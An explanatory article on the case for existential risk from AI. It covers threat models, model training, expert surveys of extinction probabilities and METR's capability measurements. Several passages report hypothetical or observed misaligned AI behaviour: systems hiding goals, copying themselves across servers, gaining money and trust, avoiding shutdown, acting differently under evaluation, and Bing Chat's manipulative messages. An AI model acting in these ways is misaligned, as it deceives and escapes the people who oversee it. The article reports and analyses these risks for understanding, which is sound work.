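# Why AI researchers worry about existential risk: rapid capability gains, poorly understood models and unexpected behaviour

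## The three premises and what a threat model is

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems bring about human extinction, or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. The worry is old. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised versions of it, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to produce. It has returned with large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Researchers who take the risk seriously disagree about how likely it is, but many of them start from the same three premises:

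1. The rapid-gains premise: AI capabilities rise fast from one model generation to the next.
2. The opacity premise: nobody can yet explain in adequate detail how large models produce their outputs.
3. The serious-harm premise: continued scaling will yield systems capable of serious harm. Scaling means improving models by using more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in training or in use.

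Unexpected behaviour is behaviour that a system's developers neither intended nor predicted. It links the premises because it is how a capable system could do harm that nobody wanted.

### What makes a risk existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002): one where a bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction alone would be a poor test. Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out anyway, if only because the universe will eventually run down, so the catastrophe lies in dying out too early. Toby Ord's later definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, also covers more than extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts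 Ord's definition and includes unrecoverable social collapse and lasting dystopia under it.

The choice between these wordings matters for AI because machines built on Earth might themselves count as Earth-originating intelligent life. If they replaced people and flourished, that would arguably be no catastrophe under Bostrom's wording. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) avoids this problem by deliberately defining the risk in terms of humanity.

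*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes existential risks from catastrophic ones by whether humanity could recover. A war that killed billions but left survivors able to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential. Permanent disempowerment would be existential even if nobody died. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes people who survive, perhaps in material comfort, with no real influence over where civilisation goes and no realistic way to regain it. Because an outcome without recovery leaves no past cases to learn from, the debate relies on premises and indirect evidence rather than the kind of record that crash statistics provide for air safety.

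### Threat models

A threat model is an account of what could cause harm, by what steps, and with what result. The term comes from computer security. An engineer who protects a bank's payment system writes down what could go wrong (a thief moves money out of customers' accounts), by what route (a stolen password, a flaw in the login page) and with what result (how much money, whose, and whether the bank can reverse the transfers). This is more useful than asking whether the system is "safe" in general, because someone can then test or block each step.

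AI companies including Meta and Anthropic have adopted threat modelling, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues. Their glossary describes it as a way to find vulnerabilities in an AI system and anticipate how people could exploit or misuse it, or how it could otherwise cause harm. Security engineers normally have an attacker in mind, but in some AI threat models the danger comes from the system itself.

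In one misuse threat model, someone with little training wants to make a dangerous pathogen, an AI system supplies the missing laboratory guidance, and an epidemic follows. In one loss-of-control threat model, a system pursues a goal its developers did not intend, hides this from them and copies itself to other computers, and people cannot shut it down. The serious-harm premise matters to both, but only the second requires the system to behave in a way its developers did not expect.

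A threat model also helps expose loose arguments. Evidence for one step does not establish the whole pathway, as Sienicki and Sienicki insist. Proof that a system can break into a server, for example, does not show whether people could contain the damage or whether society could recover. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main evidence gaps on loss of control.

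### How developers make a large model

A large model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and weights make up most of a model's parameters. Leading models have billions or trillions of parameters.

The first and most expensive stage is pretraining. Developers collect and clean a vast body of text, and the network goes through it piece by piece, assigning a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty from the probability *p* that the network gave to the actual next word, usually the negative logarithm, −ln *p*. If the text runs "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20, the penalty is 1.61. The program works out which direction of change in each weight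 would lower the penalty and shifts the weight very slightly that way. If these shifts raise the probability to 0.25, the penalty falls to 1.39. Developers repeat this over an immense quantity of text, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The procedure contains no rules about grammar, arithmetic or chemistry, and the model learns whatever it does about them because doing so lowers the penalty.

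The result is a base model, which continues text. Given an instruction, it tends to add more text of the same kind instead of following it, as Bowman (2023) explains in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*. Developers then turn it into a product in two more stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to match good human examples of the task. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect which answer people preferred or an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests.

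Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that capability gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from training after the first stage and from extra computation when a model is used. This extra computation lets the model write out its reasoning (its "chain of thought") before it answers. Developers can also turn a model into an AI agent by connecting it to a web browser, a memory and other tools, so that it works through a task over many steps with little supervision.

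People choose a neural network's training data, layout and scoring rule, but training sets the weights. When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can usually find and rewrite the faulty lines, but a neural network has no line of code for "flatter the user" or "give up on hard problems". The scoring also covers only a model's outputs, not the process that produced them, so two models could earn identical scores for quite different reasons and then behave differently in a situation that training never covered.

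### Capability and propensity

Accounts of the case for concern differ over the third premise. In some, it is that AI systems can cause serious harm, which is a claim about capability, or what a system can do. In others, it is that systems behave unexpectedly, which is mostly a claim about propensity, or what a system tends to do when it is free to choose.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an experiment that separates an AI agent's skill from its goal. Researchers trained the agent to collect a coin in a game, and during training the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent could still get around the game, but it had learned to pursue a place instead of the coin, and more skill would only have taken it to the wrong place faster. A mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend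 is called misalignment.

A capability can itself come as a surprise, which blurs the distinction between the two claims and may explain why they are so often confused. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, solved hard problems better when users asked it to write out its reasoning, but according to Bowman, people discovered this only several months after its wide public release. The developers had not predicted it, though nobody would call it misalignment.

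Large-scale harm that nobody intended requires both capability and propensity, so the argument fails if either claim is false. A system with bad tendencies but little power can do little harm. Early versions of Microsoft's Bing Chat produced bizarre and manipulative messages even though the company had tested the product extensively, but the harm was slight because the chatbot could do little beyond writing. A very capable system that reliably does as it is told is still dangerous, because a malicious user can supply the bad intention, but the threat model is then misuse, and the remedies lie in controlling who gets access.

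Bengio, Clare and colleagues add opportunity as a third condition for loss of control, meaning a deployment environment that gives the system access to important resources and permission to act on them. A system that controls cloud computers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. So a critic can grant all three premises and still resist the conclusion, by arguing that capable systems will not develop harmful tendencies or that people will not give them that access and permission.

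Opacity matters most when researchers try to judge a model's propensities. A test can show that a system is able to do something, but researchers have to infer a tendency from behaviour in many situations, including ones no tester thought of. If they could read a model's aims from its weights, much of this difficulty would go away.

The rapid-gains premise adds time pressure. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a gap, *G* = *C*<sub>AI</sub> − *C*<sub>control</sub>, between what AI systems can do and what developers, governments and other institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt. The gap widens whenever the first grows faster than the second, so rapid gains are alarming only relative to the pace of control. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is shorthand, not a measurement. The Sienickis also note that safeguards may still have some margin when the gap is widening,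 and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

### How the premises took shape

Samuel Bowman, a language-technology researcher at New York University, gave a short version in 2022, when he set up a research group on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He was concerned about systems that pursue goals in ways their owners cannot oversee. He named only two "hard requirements" for this. The systems must be competent enough, and their reasoning must be too opaque for people to audit or supervise reliably. The first seemed to him a plausible continuation of existing trends, and the second seemed the default for anything built with deep learning, the neural-network method described above.

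Bowman does not list speed as a requirement. Rapid gains are a reason to expect AI systems to meet the competence requirement soon, but slower progress to the same level would also meet it. Both requirements are only necessary conditions, so meeting them would make the danger possible without making it likely. Bowman also conceded that deception and power-seeking tend to need a system that understands its own situation fairly clearly, which he did not see in the models of the day. That is less reassuring now because, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, by the end of 2025 models regularly identified test prompts as tests.

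The following year, Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* surveyed claims that he took to be fairly widely shared among the people building these systems, most of them in private laboratories. (He was affiliated with one, Anthropic.) The first two claims are that overall gains are predictable and that specific behaviours are not. Both can be true, just as an insurer can forecast how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times the computation of OpenAI's original GPT, on a design that had hardly changed, and OpenAI forecast a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together used about 0.1% of its resources. But because specific behaviours cannot be predicted, Bowman describes a laboratory that invests in a larger model as "buying a mystery box".

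Bowman wrote that, as of early 2023, no technique could satisfactorily explain what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model used to produce an output. He found the evidence on steering models more mixed. Many control methods worked better on larger models, at least for simple tasks, which counts against the most pessimistic view. But more capable models could also better recognise when they were being trained, and so might learn to behave as expected during training and differently elsewhere.

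*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) brought the concern to a wider scientific public. It first circulated as a preprint in 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024, with 25 authors from computer science, law, economics and other fields. Its case for rapid progress rests largely on growth in inputs. Each year, spending on training the leading models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these give a roughly tenfold annual rise in effective computation, though this figure doesn't show how much more capable the models become. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also wrote that larger models are harder to interpret and that researchers could so far only test them by trial and error.

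Where they went beyond Bowman's two requirements was in sketching a threat model:

| Question | Answer in outline |
|---|---|
| What could go wrong? | An autonomous system pursues an undesirable goal, because someone built it in, because the training reward captured the intention badly, or because the system met situations that training had not covered |
| By what route? | It gains people's trust, acquires money, copies itself across servers or exploits security flaws; or companies and governments hand it important roles because human checking costs too much |
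| With what result? | An irreversible loss of control, which could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity |

The second route in the table requires only competition among the system's users, not scheming by the system itself. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also asked for separate tests of capability and propensity, and warned that tests of behaviour alone may fail if a system acts differently under evaluation. They qualified nearly every step in their account with "could" or "may", and acknowledged that there was no consensus on exactly how such risks arise. The paper explains how the danger could arise and argues for preparing early, but it does not estimate how probable any of the steps are.

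The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, states the first two premises more confidently than the third. Bengio, Clare and colleagues conclude that capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated, although progress up to 2030 could plateau or accelerate. Researchers cannot yet reliably train systems to behave as intended or explain why they produce particular outputs, and even developers often find it hard to predict how a model will acquire new abilities. The evidence reviewed on loss of control, all published before December 2025, showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would make it possible. The report attributes the disagreement among experts to uncertainty about what future systems will be able to do, what they will tend to do, and where people will deploy them.

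## What AI researchers say when surveyed

Surveys give a rough measure of whether AI researchers share these premises. The most cited ones come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it polled people who publish at leading AI venues.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in the previous year at five big AI conferences or in one leading journal. It offered participants $50 and kept the invitation vague to avoid disproportionately attracting people worried about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with a working email address.

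Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. Nearly all of them put a probability on an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from machines that outperform people at every task, and each also received one of three versions of a question about extinction:

| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
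| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Machines that outperform people at every task have an extremely bad long-run effect, "e.g. human extinction" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

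Respondents asked about extinction caused by losing control of AI gave a higher median probability than those asked about extinction from AI by any route. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. No respondent saw both versions of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but naming a mechanism seems to make the danger feel more likely.

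AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's Hungarian account, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median answer to the general extinction question was 10%, double the figure of a year earlier. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more of them choose 10%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% gave at least 10%, which is barely enough to put the median there.

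The survey answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. AI Impacts also thinks that researchers at the leading companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples from.

People often quote the result loosely. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superintelligent AI, described the median view as roughly a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all". The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, and AI Impacts did not ask respondents to divide their probability between the two outcomes.

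### What they think of the premises

Answers to the less quoted questions are better evidence of why researchers might be worried. In 2023, most respondents said their own area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. The year by which they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the answers were 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. Researchers evidently expect progress sooner than they used to, but their dates depend heavily on the question's wording.

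Respondents strongly supported the premise that AI systems are opaque. Grace and colleagues asked 912 people whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's choices, meaning that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in terms people can understand. Only 20% thought this was more likely than not. Respondents were a little more hopeful about 2043. Their median estimate was an even chance that at least some leading systems in that year could be trusted to explain their actions accurately.

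Some 82% of respondents also thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% thought the same about some systems often behaving in ways that surprise people. Neither has to be harmful. A chess program that finds an unexpected move, for example, is working as intended. Respondents were much less sure that systems would take actions to gain power, which would make surprises dangerous. It was the only one of the eleven listed traits with a median below an even chance.

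Support is weakest for the idea that scaling alone will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a March 2025 panel report, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In October 2026 the trade outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers a similar question. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough and 26% thought they might be. The second sample is small and the wording differs, so the two results don't show a trend.

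Both results are only partial evidence against the serious-harm premise. A system might help someone make a pathogen without being generally intelligent, and a breakthrough would not make the resulting systems safer. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2024 survey were concerned about serious harm, but mostly about harm that people do with AI. About 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, and around 70% in AI helping dangerous groups gain powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The figure was 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

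### Surveys with other questions

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" In its own account, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answers the title question with "our survey suggests not". Portfolio reports that 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main concern.

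This is compatible with a median of 10%, because someone can think a catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes or jobs. An open question elicits concerns people already have, whereas asking for a probability makes them consider the scenario. So the London result is good evidence that few researchers are preoccupied with extinction, and the AI Impacts result is good evidence that most do not dismiss it when asked. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts disputes the quality of the London survey, citing that survey's 4% response rate and the apparent exclusion of a fifth of completed questionnaires.

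Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The experts fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or they may not have read the arguments because they already found the risk implausible. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

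The Forecasting Research Institute asks its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel for specific predictions and later scores them. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. In spring 2026 the institute also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population. That outcome is easier to interpret than "severe disempowerment" because everyone can agree on whether it has happened. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, describes these polls as the best attempt available and concludes that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, though the odds remain worrying.

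"Catastrophic" can also mean something far milder than extinction. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes how researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland consulted 272 specialists from 37 countries. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that they estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, but losses of more than $100 billion would qualify. A severe cyberattack could cause losses that large without threatening humanity's future.

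### The 2023 statement and the warnings of 2026

The best-known public declaration is the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published in May 2023. Its single sentence called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* The statement contains no probability, date or threat model, so people with very different views could sign it. The list of signatories also can't show how many researchers would have refused.

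Individual warnings became much more urgent in the autumn of 2026. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. In posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that many executives soften their language for the press. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

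*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By November Christiano was on OpenAI's board and, speaking for himself, said there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that killed very large numbers of people, or of the government being overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him but calls this timescale an outlier, since most people who fear such outcomes still think they are more likely years than months away.

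Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave the highest of these personal estimates. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

These people may know things that most survey respondents don't, because they have worked with unreleased models, but they are not a random sample. Mother Jones describes a small community, and two of the three people it quotes are married to each other. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with Irving and other current and former laboratory staff, and acknowledges in its FAQ that the sample is unrepresentative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade recruited through personal contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.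 Someone could also collect quotations from sceptics such as Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks the takeover risk is overblown and centralised control of AI is the bigger danger.

An audience survey at Harvard suggests how much self-selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* used an adapted version of AI Impacts' general extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. Changes to the wording and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the difference, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are probably already more worried than average.

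### How much the numbers are worth

The same suspicion applies to AI Impacts' own surveys, since 85% of the people it contacted in 2023 did not take part. AI Impacts replies that the invitation did not mention risk, that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Its best argument is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median estimate of 5%, which committed worriers can't have produced. Some bias may remain, though AI Impacts found that one group with higher estimates, people who took their first degree in Asia, was less likely to respond.

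Question wording is a bigger problem. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of some other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their answers may vary less with wording, but Grace and colleagues accept that such large framing effects are a reason not to treat any one figure as an accurate guide.

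Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that estimates of extinction risk are personal judgements with a number attached, and that expertise in building AI does not make them reliable. A forecaster can get a probability from the record of similar events, as a car insurer does, or from a well-tested theory, but neither exists for human extinction by AI. Forecasters also cannot build up a track record on an event that could happen only once.

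The spread of answers fits this criticism. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes from this in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that there is no consensus for an outsider to trust. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports a similar split among 50 Nordic researchers and experts polled by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet in November 2026. Three mathematics professors put the risk by 2050 at 60–80%, others thought it low, and a third group said too little was known to give any estimate.

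AI Impacts concedes much of this, and says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. It gives two reasons for running the surveys anyway. First, people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the surveys show that this is false. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and without a good model, the guesses of many informed people may be better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. Grace and colleagues add that averaging many noisy guesses can give a fairly accurate result. That works when the errors are independent, which is doubtful here because AI researchers read the same papers and may share blind spots. The first reason is stronger because it requires only that many researchers take the risk seriously, whether their true median estimate is 5% or 10%.

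Forecasts of AI progress, unlike forecasts of extinction, can be checked against events, and researchers' forecasts have tended to be too cautious. In 2023 they expected AI to need about 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, yet by September 2026 the Los Angeles Times was reporting that AI systems had begun to answer problems that had been open for decades. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. AI experts had underestimated progress, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of forecasting geopolitical events) had underestimated it by more, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. These results are a reason to doubt the later dates in the surveys, but predicting the pace of AI progress correctly doesn't guarantee being right about whether people will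 keep control of AI.

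## How fast capabilities are rising

People who call AI progress "rapid" may mean that capabilities are rising at a high rate, that the rate itself is increasing (acceleration), or that a new model is far more capable than the one before it (a jump). Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. The evidence is strong for a high rate, fairly good for acceleration in programming and mathematics since about 2024, and thin for jumps.

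The premise of rapid gains requires only that capabilities are rising quickly. If progress also accelerated, people would have less time to prepare than past experience suggests, and sudden jumps in capability would make safety tests on one model a poor guide to the next.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

The most widely cited evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading AI models. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works now:

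1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times, and a program checks whether it succeeded.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write it is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and *h* and *b* are the numbers that make the curve fit the results best.
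4. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives *p* = 0.5, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 0.8.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those two points imply a *b* of about 0.6, which is a very shallow curve. On that curve, the model has a 56% chance of completing an eight-hour task and would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds or less. The 20-second figure is an extrapolation, since METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

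A 12-hour horizon means that a model has about an even chance of completing tasks that take people 12 hours. The model itself usually needs less time, because AI agents tend to be several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

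| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9 minutes) | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour (0.5–1.8 hours) | – |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours (2–8 hours) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4 hours) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6 hours) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours (5.3–60.6 hours) | 70 minutes |
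| Claude Mythos Preview (added May 2026) | 16 hours or more | 3 hours 6 minutes |

METR (2026) published the first three values in January, before correcting a calculation error in March. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The 50% horizon grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in just under three years. Even the least favourable comparison, from the top of GPT-4's interval to the bottom of Opus 4.6's, gives a 46-fold increase. This growth is the best evidence of rapid improvement, at least on self-contained software tasks.

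METR originally estimated that the time horizon of AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With more tasks and new testing software, it found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Others estimate that the recent doubling time is about four months.

These rates produce very different horizons within a year. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would grow in 12 months to about 52 hours with a seven-month doubling time, 128 hours with a four-month doubling time and 275 hours with an 89-day doubling time. In 40-hour working weeks, a model could then handle tasks of just over one week, about three weeks or nearly seven weeks, respectively.

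### Acceleration and jumps

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows exponentially at a constant rate. Acceleration here means that the doubling time gets shorter, and METR's later figures suggest that it has shortened.

Part of the apparent speed-up in AI progress may come from the scale used to measure it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of around six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour the following February,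 so models crossed much of this easier range during the period when progress seemed to speed up.

The easy stretch can't explain the growth that followed, however. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from one hour to about 12 in roughly a year, doubling about every three and a half months. Even if the true value for Opus 4.6 is at the bottom of its interval, the horizon doubled about every five months.

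The Epoch Capabilities Index is a check that relies less on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built it to combine many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. Some benchmarks are much harder than others and few AI models have been tested on all of them, so the index uses a statistical model, like those behind standardised school exams, instead of averaging the scores. The statistical model estimates a capability *C* for each AI model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each benchmark. It predicts that an AI model will score 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>) on a benchmark, and a computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best match all the known scores at once. An AI model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high *C* even if it was never tested on the easy ones.

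The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a five-point rise has coincided with roughly one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that measure, 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to the four-month figure. The two measures are not fully independent, because the same kinds of programming and mathematics tests influence both.

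Epoch AI found evidence that AI progress has accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both subjects suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. The acceleration may therefore not extend to work that is harder to check.

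The recent faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about METR's January figures, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning is that developers could raise spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection. Measuring acceleration requires a scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. No measure of AI capability has this property, so progress across the same models could seem to speed up on one scale and slow down on another. This weakens precise claims about acceleration more than it weakens the claim that progress is fast, because no sensible scale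 would make the difference between a three-minute task and a 12-hour one look small.

Jumps between successive models are harder to establish. The clearest candidate is Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was more than two and a half times that of Opus 4.6. In April 2026 the longest measured 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that its median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open. But the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 2 hours 50 minutes, so much of the apparent jump could be measurement error.

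*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested what GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026, could do without writing out its reasoning. Astra could probably complete half of the tasks that take a person some length of time between 15 and 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because it solved nearly all the tasks in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. Such a large miss within months shows how poorly a smooth trend can predict the next model, although a single miss doesn't show that jumps are common.

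### Objections to the measurements

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The times for the rest are estimates. This is a large part of why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from five to 60 hours. Better measurements would be expensive, since timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of paid work.

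An independent reanalysis suggests that this uncertainty affects the horizons much more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the calculation, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is less affected because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. An error that gets worse with task length would change the growth rate, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which is one likely cause of such an error.

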